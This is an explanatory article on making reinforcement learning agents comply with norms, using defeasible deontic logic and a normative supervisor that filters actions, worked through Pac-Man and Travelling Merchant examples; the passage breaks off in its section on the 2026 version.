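# Constructing compliant action sets for reinforcement learning agents under normative constraints

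## What does it mean for a learning agent to comply with norms?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives numerical rewards and penalties, and over many attempts settles on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Norms are the legal, social or ethical obligations, prohibitions and permissions that define acceptable behaviour in a community. The behaviour that earns the most reward can easily violate a norm. In the arcade game Pac-Man, for example, the player's character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts wander around. For a short while after eating a "power pellet", Pac-Man can also eat the ghosts, which are worth 200 points each, compared with 10 for an ordinary pellet. Suppose a new rule forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts. When a vulnerable ghost is in the next cell, eating it very often has the highest expected reward, and an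 agent trained only on the score will then eat it.

One remedy leaves the trained agent unchanged but restricts its choices. At each step, a separate module works out which actions comply with the norms, and the agent picks the most rewarding of them. The other remedy changes what the agent learns, typically by penalizing it during training whenever it breaks a norm. Neufeld's (2023) TU Wien dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, develops both.

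Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that when an agent learns to comply, even a small change in the norms means retraining it from scratch, and nobody can tell from the trained agent why a given action complies. Restricting the agent to compliant actions has a different weakness. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) describes a self-driving car that has planned a route down a private road it may not use. The module that restricts its actions stops the car at the entrance and it has to turn round, whereas a car that had learned the rule would have planned another route from the start.

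### The learning problem

Both remedies start from the same mathematical model, the labelled Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a function A that gives the actions A(s) available in each state s, a probability P(s, a, s′) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The labelled version adds a function L that attaches to each state the atomic facts true in it, such as "at a dangerous place" or "carrying ore". Ordinary reinforcement learning can do without these labels, but they are useful here because people write norms about things like danger and property, not about individual numbered states. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, attach labels to state-action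 pairs instead, so that a norm can concern what the agent does as well as the state it is in.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 three steps from now counts as 72.9. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent had the correct Q-values for the best policy, it could act well by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

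Q-learning, the standard method in this literature, estimates those values from experience, without any prior knowledge of the probabilities P. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects the old estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update.

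Suppose the estimate for stepping north onto a vulnerable ghost is 100, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Pac-Man steps north, earns 200 points for the ghost and loses 1 for the time step, so r = 199. If the best Q-value in the new state is 150, the new estimate is 199 + 0.9 × 150 = 334. The stored value moves a tenth of the way from 100 to 334, to 123.4, so the agent now rates eating the ghost slightly higher. The prohibition is not part of this calculation. The two remedies are to include it in r as a penalty, or to use it to narrow the set of actions from which the agent chooses after training.

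Training also needs some exploration. Commonly, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best. An agent that learns norms from penalties will therefore generally have to break some of them in training to learn the penalties.

### Norms and how they interact

Regulative norms are obligations, prohibitions and permissions. They are usually conditional. O(p|q) means that p is obligatory when q holds, and a prohibition F(p|q) is an obligation of the opposite, O(¬p|q). The agent violates O(p|q) in any state where q is true and p is false. An agent cannot violate a permission. A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, while a strong permission is an explicit exception to one, such as permission to eat the blue ghost despite a rule against eating ghosts.

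Norms differ somewhat from the safety constraints that engineers usually impose on learning agents. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, stress that norms define ideal behaviour, which may differ from actual behaviour, so any treatment of norms has to cover what happens when the agent breaks one. People also expect more from an agent than safety. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the Vienna group's work, describes a hypothetical self-driving car that never collides with anything but drives so oddly or rudely that human drivers around it react unsafely.

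Constitutive norms take the form "in context C, X counts as Y". They link brute facts, which hold whether or not there are any human institutions, to what the philosopher John Searle called institutional facts, which make sense only within such institutions. Constitutive norms forbid nothing themselves, but without them a breach of a prohibition may go unnoticed. Neufeld gives the example of the prohibition "do not violate patient privacy" and the constitutive norm "accessing file X counts as violating patient privacy". If an agent opens file X, the constitutive norm is needed to identify the breach, because the prohibition mentions privacy but not the file.

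For this reason he defines a normative system as a set of constitutive norms, a set of regulative norms and a mechanism for resolving conflicts. Whether an action violates the system is then derived from all three parts and the current facts, using a logic of obligations.

A programmer can do some of this reasoning in advance and give the agent a flat list of separate constraints, such as not opening file X and not opening file Y. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022) show how to fold an exception into the condition of a norm. An obligation to do p, with permission to skip it when q holds, becomes a single obligation to do p when q does not hold. They concede that this is tedious, and it gets harder as the system grows. The list is also hard to maintain, because anyone who later changes what counts as a privacy violation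 has to find every entry that depended on the old definition.

The list works even less well when norms conflict. In a direct conflict, the same thing is both obligatory and forbidden, while in an indirect one, two things are obligatory and the agent cannot do both. Either way, the agent needs to prioritize between the norms, and a simple ranking may not settle every case. Neufeld's dissertation opens with Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, in which a robot's duty to obey orders officially outranks its duty to protect itself. But its orders were given weakly and the robot was expensive, so the two duties balance out, and it circles a selenium deposit on Mercury without reaching it.

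Contrary-to-duty obligations come into force because the agent has violated another obligation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) traces the classic example to a 1963 paper by Chisholm. The AIhub piece gives an everyday example in which a driver must keep ten metres from the cars in front and behind. If the car behind has come closer than that, the driver should slow down to open up more space ahead.

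Forrester's "gentle murder" example from 1984 shows the difficulty best. In it, you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. If compliance means satisfying both obligations, a compliant agent never kills, so the second obligation never applies and deleting it would change nothing. An agent that does kill has already failed to comply, and under this standard it has no reason to prefer a gentle killing to a brutal one. A relaxed standard could excuse a breach as long as the agent keeps the obligation that the breach triggers, but then the first obligation has no effect, and an agent that murders gently counts as compliant. Neufeld and colleagues proved both results for norms written as temporal-logic constraints, the second under some extra assumptions about the other norms in the system. Capturing both obligations requires a ranking of outcomes, with not killing at the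 top and brutal killing at the bottom, which a pass-or-fail test cannot express.

Such rankings matter most in a normative deadlock, a state in which every available action violates some norm. A deadlock can arise even when the norms don't conflict, because it depends on what the agent can do in its current state. For example, if the street leading to the private road is one-way, a car that reaches the entrance must either drive on illegally or reverse illegally. The norms are still compatible, since a driver who had turned off earlier would have kept them all. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* suggests that when the agent's own actions led to the deadlock, one might want to punish every available action, though by different amounts.

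An action complies if, given the facts, it fulfils every obligation in force. A run complies if every action in it does. When some violations are unavoidable, the sensible aim is to have few of them, but avoiding a violation now can mean more violations overall, because a compliant action may lead to a state where two violations are unavoidable. Neufeld measures a policy by its expected number of non-compliant steps over a run, discounted in the same way as rewards.

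### The two test games

Most of the experiments use two small games. In "vegan" Pac-Man, which Neufeld and colleagues adapted from a 2019 study by Noothigattu and colleagues, the agent can move north, south, east or west, or stop, in a maze of 20 by 11 cells. The maze has 97 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange, which move randomly. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food and loses by colliding with a ghost that isn't "scared". Power pellets make ghosts scared temporarily, and Pac-Man eats a scared ghost if they collide. The vegan rule forbids eating either ghost, while a "vegetarian" variant allows eating the blue one.

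The highest possible score is 2170 points. A player who follows the rule against eating ghosts can score at most 1370, because eating four ghosts is worth 800 points. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) keeps the same point values but uses a smaller maze of 5 by 18 cells, with 55 food pellets and a top score of 1795.

The Travelling Merchant is the Vienna group's own invention, which Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni introduced in 2022. A merchant crosses a forest, laid out as a grid, to reach a market on the far side. Some cells contain trees or rocks. The action "extract" turns a tree into wood or a rock into ore, and "pickup" adds the result to the merchant's inventory (a later version merges the two). The merchant cannot backtrack. In dangerous areas bandits attack, and it has three possible responses:

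- It can fight, which ends the attack and saves the goods.
- It can unload its inventory, which gives the goods to the bandits and also ends the attack.
- It can try to escape. In the published experiments this always fails, so the merchant takes damage and the attack goes on.

The state labels record what kind of cell the merchant is in, whether it is under attack and what it is carrying. Some versions also record what is in the neighbouring cells or whether the sun has set. The merchant receives rewards for gathering resources and for delivering them to the market. The merchant's figures in the table below come from Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan and apply to one small example map.

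| Game | Event | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Eating a food pellet | +10 |
| Pac-Man | Each time step | −1 |
| Pac-Man | Eating a scared ghost | +200 |
| Pac-Man | Winning (all food eaten) | +500 |
| Pac-Man | Losing (collision with a ghost that is not scared) | −500 |
| Merchant | Extracting a resource | +50 |
| Merchant | Each item unloaded at the market | +100 |
| Merchant | Unloading anywhere else | a penalty |
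| Merchant | Maximum damage, after 15 failed escapes | −50 |

Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, so an agent can eat one partly through bad luck. The merchant's world is fully deterministic in these experiments, so any violation there comes from the map, the norms or the method. On the original map, the merchant has to pass through one dangerous area to leave home. Further on, the richer of two routes passes through a second dangerous area, which the merchant can avoid by giving up some of the goods. With no norms in force, the best policy is to take the richer route and fight the bandits in both areas. Under a rule against entering dangerous areas, the first violation is therefore unavoidable, while the second depends on which route the merchant chooses.

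## How does the logic derive what is obligatory or forbidden?

A program can detect from the state's labels that the merchant has entered a dangerous area. To determine whether the merchant was allowed to enter, it also needs the norms in a form it can process. The Vienna group uses defeasible deontic logic for this. "Deontic" means the logic deals with obligations and permissions. "Defeasible" means its rules hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them, so, unlike in classical logic, a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

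Older deontic logics handle conflicting norms badly. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses Plato's dilemma, in which a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner but her child needs to go to hospital. In Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known system, two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory. Most of the alternatives lack either a way to handle exceptions or an efficient theorem prover, but defeasible deontic logic has both. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses it to encode laws for robots.

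### Facts, rules and superiority

A defeasible theory consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules, known as the superiority relation. Facts are simple statements that the theory treats as certain, such as "attacked" or its negation, ¬attacked. A rule has its conditions before an arrow and its conclusion after it. Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, illustrates the three kinds of rule with birds:

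- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. Emus are birds: emu → bird.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it. Birds fly: bird ⇒ flies.
- A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion. The rule heavy ⇝ ¬flies stops us from concluding that a heavy bird flies, but it doesn't let us conclude that the bird can't fly.

Suppose we add the rule that birds with broken wings don't fly, brokenWing ⇒ ¬flies. For a bird with a broken wing, the old and new rules contradict each other, so neither conclusion follows. If the theory ranks the new rule above the old one, we can conclude that the bird doesn't fly. The ranking must not contain cycles, and it only affects rules whose conclusions negate each other.

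### Writing norms as rules

The deontic version labels each arrow C or O. Rules marked C are constitutive and establish facts, while rules marked O are regulative and establish obligations. So bird ⇒C flies means that birds usually fly, and bird ⇒O flies would mean that they ought to.

| Norm | Form of the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| If q, then p is obligatory | q ⇒O p | danger, attacked ⇒O negotiate |
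| If q, then p is forbidden | q ⇒O ¬p | ⇒O ¬danger |
| If q, then p is permitted | q ⇝O p | weekend, emergency ⇝O useCar |
| In context c, x counts as y | x, c →C y | unload, attacked →C negotiate |

In Neufeld's merchant examples, one rule forbids the merchant to be in a dangerous area. This rule has no conditions, so it always applies. Another rule obliges the merchant to negotiate if bandits attack it there. The logic treats being in danger while ¬danger is obligatory as a violation, not a contradiction.

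The car example, an exception to a ban on driving at weekends when the air is polluted, comes from *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012). The paper also shows why a permission shouldn't be an ordinary regulative rule. Suppose drivers may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign allows it. If we write the exception as "lights, sign ⇒O uTurn" and rank it above the ban, every driver who sees the sign is obliged to turn round. A defeater avoids this because it blocks the ban without creating a duty. Another option is a permissive rule, written with ⇒P, which produces an explicit permission that other rules can use as a condition.

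Constitutive norms about actions are harder to handle. From "jaywalking counts as breaking the law" and "breaking the law is forbidden", we would like to derive that jaywalking is forbidden. The logic doesn't allow this, because a constitutive rule only lets us derive facts. If someone jaywalks, it follows that they have broken the law, but not that jaywalking is forbidden. In the first version of their system, Neufeld and colleagues therefore rewrote such norms as regulative rules. The jaywalking norm becomes O(¬breakLaw) ⇒O ¬jaywalk, meaning that if breaking the law is forbidden, so is jaywalking.

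### How a proof works

A conclusion is definite if it follows from facts and strict rules alone. It is defeasible if it also rests on rules that could have been defeated. A statement is provable if there is a proof of it, and refuted if the logic can show that there is no proof. "Refuted" therefore doesn't mean "false". These distinctions give four tags:

- +Δ: definitely provable
- −Δ: definitely refuted
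- +∂: defeasibly provable
- −∂: defeasibly refuted

Each tag also takes the letter C for facts or O for obligations. So +∂O p means that p is obligatory, +∂O ¬p means that p is forbidden, and −∂O ¬p means that p is not forbidden (weakly permitted).

No statement can be both provable and refuted, but some are neither. If the only rule in a theory is p → p, then p cannot be proved, and it cannot be refuted either, because checking p leads back to p.

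Most norms are defeasible rules, so the important tag is +∂O. Leaving aside obligations that are already definite, proving +∂O p takes three steps:

1. Find a strict or defeasible regulative rule for p that is applicable, meaning that all its conditions are provable.
2. List every regulative rule for ¬p, including the defeaters.
3. Show that each rule on the list either has a refuted condition or is weaker than some applicable rule for p.

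(The opposite obligation must also not be definitely provable.) Neufeld and colleagues describe the steps as an argument, the counter-arguments and their rebuttal.

The rule that wins in step 3 need not be the one found in step 1. In Maher's example, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which both suggest that it is a mammal, but it lays eggs and has a bill, which both suggest that it isn't. If the monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule, the logic classifies the platypus as a mammal, even though neither winning rule beats both opposing rules.

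When two applicable rules conflict and neither ranks higher, both obligations fail at step 3. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. Without a ranking, an ambulance is neither forbidden nor obliged to enter, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. If a programmer forgets to rank two norms, then, neither is binding where they conflict. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins consider, among other questions, whether permissions should follow from a conflict at all in legal settings.

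### A worked derivation

Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids people to engage in credit activities without a licence. Governatori and colleagues turn this into two rules, given here without the penalty for now:

- r1: ⇒O ¬credit
- r2: licence ⇒P credit
- r2 > r1

Take someone with no licence, so that "licence" is not among the facts. Is credit activity forbidden, that is, does +∂O ¬credit hold?

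1. Rule r1 supports ¬credit and has no conditions, so it is applicable.
2. The only rule for the opposite conclusion is r2.
3. Rule r2 requires a licence, and there is none, so it drops out.

Nothing else opposes r1, so credit activity is forbidden.

If the fact "licence" is added, steps 1 and 2 are the same, but in step 3 all of r2's conditions hold. The prohibition would still hold only if an applicable obligation rule for ¬credit ranked above r2, but the only candidate, r1, ranks below it. The proof fails and the tag changes to −∂O ¬credit, so credit activity is no longer forbidden.

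It is also explicitly permitted. Proving a permission takes the same three steps, except that only obligation rules can oppose it, since permission to do something is compatible with permission not to. Rule r2 is applicable and outranks r1, which opposes it, so the permission is provable.

If we delete "r2 > r1", the prohibition still fails for licence holders, because r1 still doesn't outrank r2. But we can no longer derive the explicit permission, or anything that would have followed from it by other rules.

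The Act also sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units, which Governatori and colleagues include by extending r1 to a chain:

r1: ⇒O ¬credit ⊗ penalty

The symbol ⊗ means that if someone violates the obligation before it, the one after it comes into force. So if an unlicensed person engages in credit activity, the logic derives an obligation to pay the penalty. The same duties could be written as two separate rules, but then a person who breaks the first and pays the penalty has still violated a norm. Under the chain, that person counts as compliant, though to a lower degree. The chain therefore suits a contract that charges interest on late payments better than it suits the gentle murderer example. The merchant's duty to negotiate when attacked is a separate rule.

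### Speed, and the programs that do the work

An agent may need new conclusions at every step, so it has to derive them quickly. Maher proved that all the conclusions of a theory can be computed in time proportional to the theory's size. For default logic, another way of reasoning with exceptions, the comparable task is co-NP-hard even with severe restrictions on the rules, and no known method for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case.

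Maher's algorithm derives conclusions by deleting conditions and rules. Given the rule b, c, d ⇒ a, it deletes b from the conditions once b is proved. When all three conditions have been deleted, there is an argument for a. If any condition is refuted, the algorithm deletes the whole rule. When there is an argument for a and no rules for ¬a are left, a is defeasibly provable (assuming ¬a is not definite). Each condition and each rule can be deleted only once, and the data structure links all occurrences of a statement, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for them. Conflicts add little work because only ¬a can conflict with a.

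This simple version has no defeaters or ranking, so the algorithm first translates them into ordinary rules. The translation enlarges the theory by at most a constant factor, though Maher found that it slowed the program's start-up considerably. Governatori and colleagues adapted the algorithm to obligations and permissions, handled the ranking directly, and proved that the adapted algorithm still runs in linear time.

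The result assumes that the rules contain no variables. A rule about "any ghost in any cell" has to be expanded into a separate rule for every ghost and cell, which makes the theory larger. For one variant of defeasible logic, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear complexity without variables but exponential complexity for arbitrary theories. Neufeld and colleagues had this problem of growth in Pac-Man, where rules determine whether a ghost is within reach. They found it faster to generate the rules for the current positions at each step than to give the prover every possible rule at once.

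The prover is SPINdle, an open-source Java program. Lam and Governatori report in *The making of SPINdle* that it can handle theories with over a million rules. SPINdle takes a theory and returns the tags for every statement in it. It also logs whether each rule is applicable, discarded (because a condition fails) or defeated. Someone who wants to know why an action was forbidden can therefore look up which norm applied and which exceptions failed. The normative supervisor uses the tags to decide which actions to let through.

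Governatori (2024), in *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, built a newer implementation in answer set programming, where the programmer writes rules and a general-purpose solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy them. It is a meta-program, meaning it encodes the logic itself and takes the particular norms as data. He tested it on a recent set of benchmarks. Houdini, another Java reasoner, also computes all the conclusions of a theory. In *Extraction of Defeasible Proofs as Explanations*, Pasetto, Cristani and colleagues work on extracting Houdini's proofs to explain those conclusions.

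### What the logic cannot express

The logic has no notion of time. A theory describes the facts that are true and the obligations in force at a single moment. One can write invoice ⇒O payWithin7Days, but the logic treats "payWithin7Days" as a single unit, so another program has to track the deadline and supply the fact that the customer has or hasn't paid in time. The same goes for a duty to do one thing before another, or to keep doing something until some event occurs. Temporal logic is designed for such norms, and some of the later methods use it.

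The logic also struggles with indirect conflicts, such as Plato's dilemma. The rules there might be:

- r1: appointment ⇒O meetFriend
- r2: emergency ⇒O helpChild
- r2 > r1

The ranking has no effect here because meeting a friend and helping a child are not opposites. The logic therefore derives both obligations, and the woman cannot avoid violating one of them. Preventing this requires a further rule that states the conflict explicitly, r3: O(helpChild) ⇒ O ¬meetFriend, ranked above r1. The logic then forbids meeting the friend in an emergency.

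Neufeld's implementation automatically adds rules of this kind for the agent's own actions. Since the agent can take only one action at a time, an obligation to take one forbids all the others. But many clashes depend on the environment, like the one-way street that leads to a private road, and a programmer has to foresee each one.

Superiority compares rules only in pairs, even when the programmer has spelled out every clash, so it can't add up several minor duties to outweigh a major one. Hatschka and colleagues' method can, because it writes norms directly in answer set programming as "weak constraints", each with a priority level and a weight. The solver minimizes the total weight of the violated constraints, starting with the highest level. If three minor duties each have weight 1 and a major one on the same level has weight 3, violating all three minor duties is as bad as violating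 the major one.

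## How does a normative supervisor build the set of compliant actions?

The normative supervisor is a separate program that Neufeld and colleagues inserted in 2021 between a trained agent's localization module and its policy. The localization module identifies the agent's current state s and lists the actions available there. The supervisor shortens this list to the compliant set A_C(s), the available actions that violate no norm. The policy, which normally picks the action with the highest Q-value from the full list, then chooses from A_C(s) instead.

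The Q-values themselves stay the same, so the agent behaves exactly as it was trained to whenever its favourite action complies.

The supervisor needs fairly little information. In the Pac-Man case in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), it receives Pac-Man's position, the ghosts' positions, whether the ghosts are scared, and the available actions. It receives nothing about walls, because the localization module handles them, or about food, because no norm mentions it. It also doesn't need the transition probabilities. According to *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, a function that gives the facts true in each state is enough.

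The drawback is that the supervisor evaluates an action using only the current facts and the rules that apply to them. Its conclusions are also only as accurate as the agent's information about its surroundings. A computer game provides exact positions, but a robot would have to estimate them from its sensors.

### One decision in Pac-Man

Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in column 2, row 5. There are no walls nearby, so Pac-Man can go north, south, east or west, or stop. Going north has the highest Q-value, because eating the ghost earns 200 points.

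Two translators turn this situation into a defeasible theory. The front-end translator converts the agent's data into facts, in this case the two positions and "scared". In an environment with state labels, it adds each label of the current state as a fact, along with the negation of every other label. The back-end translator converts the norms into rules. The vegan norm becomes ⇒O ¬eat, a defeasible rule, so that a programmer can add exceptions later.

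Pac-Man has no action called "eat", however, so the programmer has to specify which moves count as eating. The ghosts' random movement complicates this. If Pac-Man goes north, a ghost may come south and meet it, or may move away.

Neufeld and colleagues chose what they call a "cautious" model, in which an action that could reasonably lead to a violation counts as one. Going north counts as eating a scared ghost if the ghost is at most one step from the cell where Pac-Man would land. In the example, Pac-Man would land in row 4 and the ghost is in row 5, so going north counts as eating, even though the ghost may well go elsewhere. If the ghost were in row 4, right next to Pac-Man, stopping would also count as eating, because the ghost could step onto Pac-Man.

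This caution accounts for where a ghost may move, but not for whether it is about to become scared. If Pac-Man and an ordinary ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it. The supervisor allows this move because the ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks.

For the move north, the theory contains three relevant rules:

- r1: ⇒O ¬eat
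- r2: pacman(2,3), ghost(2,5) →C northRange
- r3: scared, northRange, O(¬eat) ⇒O ¬north

Rule r3 is the norm "going north counts as eating", rewritten in the same way as the jaywalking norm so that a prohibition on eating also applies to going north.

The theorem prover SPINdle now derives the conclusions:

1. Nothing opposes r1, so eating is forbidden: +∂O ¬eat.
2. The positions match r2, so the ghost is in range to the north.
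3. All three conditions of r3 hold and nothing opposes it, so going north is forbidden: +∂O ¬north.

None of the other four actions would bring Pac-Man within range of the ghost, so the theory doesn't forbid them. The supervisor deletes north from the list and passes the rest to the agent. If the Q-values are 120 for north, 90 for east and less for the others, Pac-Man goes east.

In their 2022 article, Neufeld and colleagues used a theory for vegan Pac-Man that rarely had more than 50 rules. On a laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to draw its conclusions, and 97 milliseconds at most.

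### The 2021 definition and procedure

The 2021 paper defines what the supervisor should produce in terms of "solutions". A solution is a course of action, which for some agents could combine several actions. A set of compliant solutions must meet four conditions:

- It is not empty.
- Its solutions consist only of possible actions.
- Its solutions violate no norms.
- Its solutions are internally consistent.

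Internal consistency means that no solution combines actions that cannot be taken together. A reinforcement learning agent takes one action at a time, so each solution is a single action and this condition holds automatically.

The supervisor builds the set from SPINdle's output in four steps:

1. If SPINdle does not return a full set of conclusions, return the empty set.
2. Ignore all conclusions that are not about a possible action.
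3. Put every action that is provably obligatory (+∂O a) into every solution.
4. Discard every action that is provably forbidden (+∂O ¬a) from every solution.

Neufeld and colleagues sketch a proof that the result is either compliant or empty. If a solution were inconsistent, the theory would make some action both obligatory and forbidden. SPINdle would then return neither conclusion, and step 1 would produce the empty set. Step 2 ensures that only possible actions remain. Steps 3 and 4 exclude any solution that leaves out an obligatory action or includes a forbidden one, so any remaining solution violates no norm.

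Contradictions of this kind are rare in practice. If two defeasible norms conflict and neither is ranked above the other, they cancel each other out, so a contradiction requires a clash among the facts and strict rules or a cycle in the ranking. The 2022 article proves that contradictions cannot occur in vegan Pac-Man, because all the regulative rules there are prohibitions and no two of them have opposite conclusions.

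The proof has a gap, though. It assumes that whenever an action violates a norm, SPINdle derives either a prohibition of that action or an obligation to take a different one. That depends on how the programmer translated the norms.

### One action at a time

Step 3 matters when a norm requires a particular action. The supervisor then uses "non-concurrence" rules, which it adds automatically because the agent can take only one action at a time. If a new norm obliged Pac-Man to stop, these rules would forbid it to go north, south, east or west. Five actions need 20 such rules, one for each ordered pair. Vegan Pac-Man doesn't need these rules, because it has prohibitions but no obligations to act.

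The non-concurrence rules make step 3 redundant, because deleting the forbidden actions is then enough. Neufeld's 2024 article uses this to condense the original test into one line:

A_C(s) = { a ∈ A(s) : the theory for s does not prove +∂O ¬a }

In words, an action complies unless SPINdle can prove that the action itself is forbidden.

### The merchant who may unload or sing

This test works for vegan Pac-Man, but it fails for some quite ordinary norms. Neufeld's 2023 dissertation describes the problem in abstract form, and the 2024 article illustrates it with the merchant. Bandits have attacked the merchant in a dangerous area, where this norm applies:

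danger, attacked ⇒O negotiate

There are two ways to negotiate. Unloading the goods counts as negotiating when the merchant is under attack, and in this version of the game singing always does. If the merchant can unload, sing, fight or try to escape, the compliant set should be {unload, sing}.

The rewriting that worked for Pac-Man doesn't help here. It would give the rules O(¬negotiate) ⇒O ¬unload and O(¬negotiate) ⇒O ¬sing, which apply only when negotiating is forbidden. But negotiating is obligatory, so neither applies. SPINdle can't forbid any of the four actions, so the supervisor lets the merchant fight.

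To exclude fighting, the theory has to pass the obligation down from negotiating to the concrete actions. The obvious way is to reverse the rules:

- c1: O(negotiate), attacked ⇒O unload
- c2: O(negotiate) ⇒O sing

If unloading were the only way to negotiate, c1 would make it obligatory, the non-concurrence rules would forbid every other action, and the compliant set would be {unload}. With both rules in place, c1 requires the merchant to unload and c2 requires it to sing, so the non-concurrence rules forbid each action because the other is obligatory. The theory then contains a conflict, although the norms themselves are compatible.

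A programmer could rank the rules so that unloading takes priority, but singing would then wrongly count as a violation. Removing the non-concurrence rules would end the conflict, but SPINdle can't derive that fighting is forbidden without them, so all four actions would count as compliant again.

The problem is that the merchant must unload or sing, but neither action is obligatory on its own. A rule in defeasible deontic logic can have only one statement as its conclusion, so it cannot conclude "unload or sing". Neufeld allows that some other general translation might exist, but takes the need for such workarounds as a sign that the supervisor's notion of a violation was wrong.

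### The repaired definition

The 2024 article starts from the idea that a violation occurs when something ought to be the case but isn't. To check an action, the supervisor first adds it to the theory as a fact, as if the agent had already taken it. The action then violates the norms if there is any statement p for which SPINdle returns both of these conclusions:

- +∂O p: p is provably obligatory.
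- −∂C p: p is refuted as a fact.

If viol(s, a) is the set of violations found in this way, the new compliant set is

A_C(s) = { a ∈ A(s) : viol(s, a) is empty }

The obligation can now concern anything mentioned in the theory, not just the action, including institutional facts such as negotiating. Constitutive norms about actions therefore don't need rewriting, and "x counts as y in context c" becomes x, c →C y whether or not x is an action. The non-concurrence rules also become ordinary constitutive rules, such as unload →C ¬sing.

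The merchant's theory now contains the obligation to negotiate and two plain rules:

- unload, attacked →C negotiate
- sing →C negotiate

The supervisor runs SPINdle once for each action:

| Action added as a fact | Is negotiating obligatory? | Is "negotiate" provable as a fact? | Compliant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload | Yes | Yes, because the merchant is under attack | Yes |
| Sing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
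| Fight | Yes | No | No |
| Escape | Yes | No | No |

The result is correctly {unload, sing}, and the policy picks whichever has the higher Q-value. The conflict disappears because the theory never derives an obligation to unload or an obligation to sing. If the merchant unloads, the non-concurrence rule establishes that it isn't singing, but no norm requires it to sing.

### What the repair costs

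Under the new definition, an obligation counts as violated unless there is proof that the agent has fulfilled it. This suits duties to do something. In Neufeld's example, someone who ought to buy milk violates that duty by not buying any. The definition is awkward for duties that people fulfil by refraining from an action.

In Neufeld's dissertation, a merchant must be environmentally friendly. Extracting wood from a tree counts as deforestation, and deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly. Without a further rule, walking past the tree would also be a violation, because nothing would prove that the merchant was being environmentally friendly. The dissertation therefore adds a default rule, ⇒C environment, under which the merchant is environmentally friendly unless something shows otherwise. When the merchant extracts wood, the strict rule about deforestation defeats the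 default. The jaywalking norm needs the same kind of default rule, since otherwise a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would be breaking the law.

Some permissions also become harder to express. Suppose a car may not proceed at a red light, turning right counts as proceeding, and a special permission allows right turns when it is safe. The old test checks whether turning right is forbidden, so the permission only has to block that prohibition. The new test treats the turn as a fact, from which it follows that the car has proceeded. Proceeding is still forbidden, because the permission applies only to turning right.

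The dissertation fixes this by adding the action as a defeasible assumption instead of a fact, and letting the permission block that assumption. The supervisor then evaluates a permitted right turn as though the car had not turned. This removes the false violation, but it can also stop other norms from applying to the turn, such as a rule that drivers must signal when they turn right.

Finally, the new test takes more computing because it runs the prover once for every available action, while the old one runs it once per state. At the average of 1.1 milliseconds per run, Pac-Man's five actions would take about 5.5 milliseconds. The new test saves some of this time when no action complies, because it has already counted each action's violations, which the supervisor needs to find the least bad action. With the old test, the supervisor has to run the prover again for every action. In his dissertation,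 Neufeld used the old test for Pac-Man, where each experiment ran for 1,000 games, and the new one for the merchant.

The dissertation proves that the new test's output is also either compliant or empty. This result is more useful than the 2021 one because its definition of violation covers obligations about abstract actions. It still cannot protect against a programmer who forgets a norm or gets a rule wrong. For example, if nobody had written down that singing counts as negotiating, the supervisor would have removed singing.

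### The 2026 version

Neufeld and van Berkel (2026), in *Normative Narrator*, keep the idea of checking each action separately but replace the logic. Their module uses deolingo, a solver that extends answer set programming with obligations and prohibitions. For each available action, deolingo computes an answer set, which contains all the facts and obligations that hold if the agent takes that action. The module then counts two kinds of violation:

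- obligations to bring about p where p is missing from the answer set
- prohibitions of p where p is in the answer set

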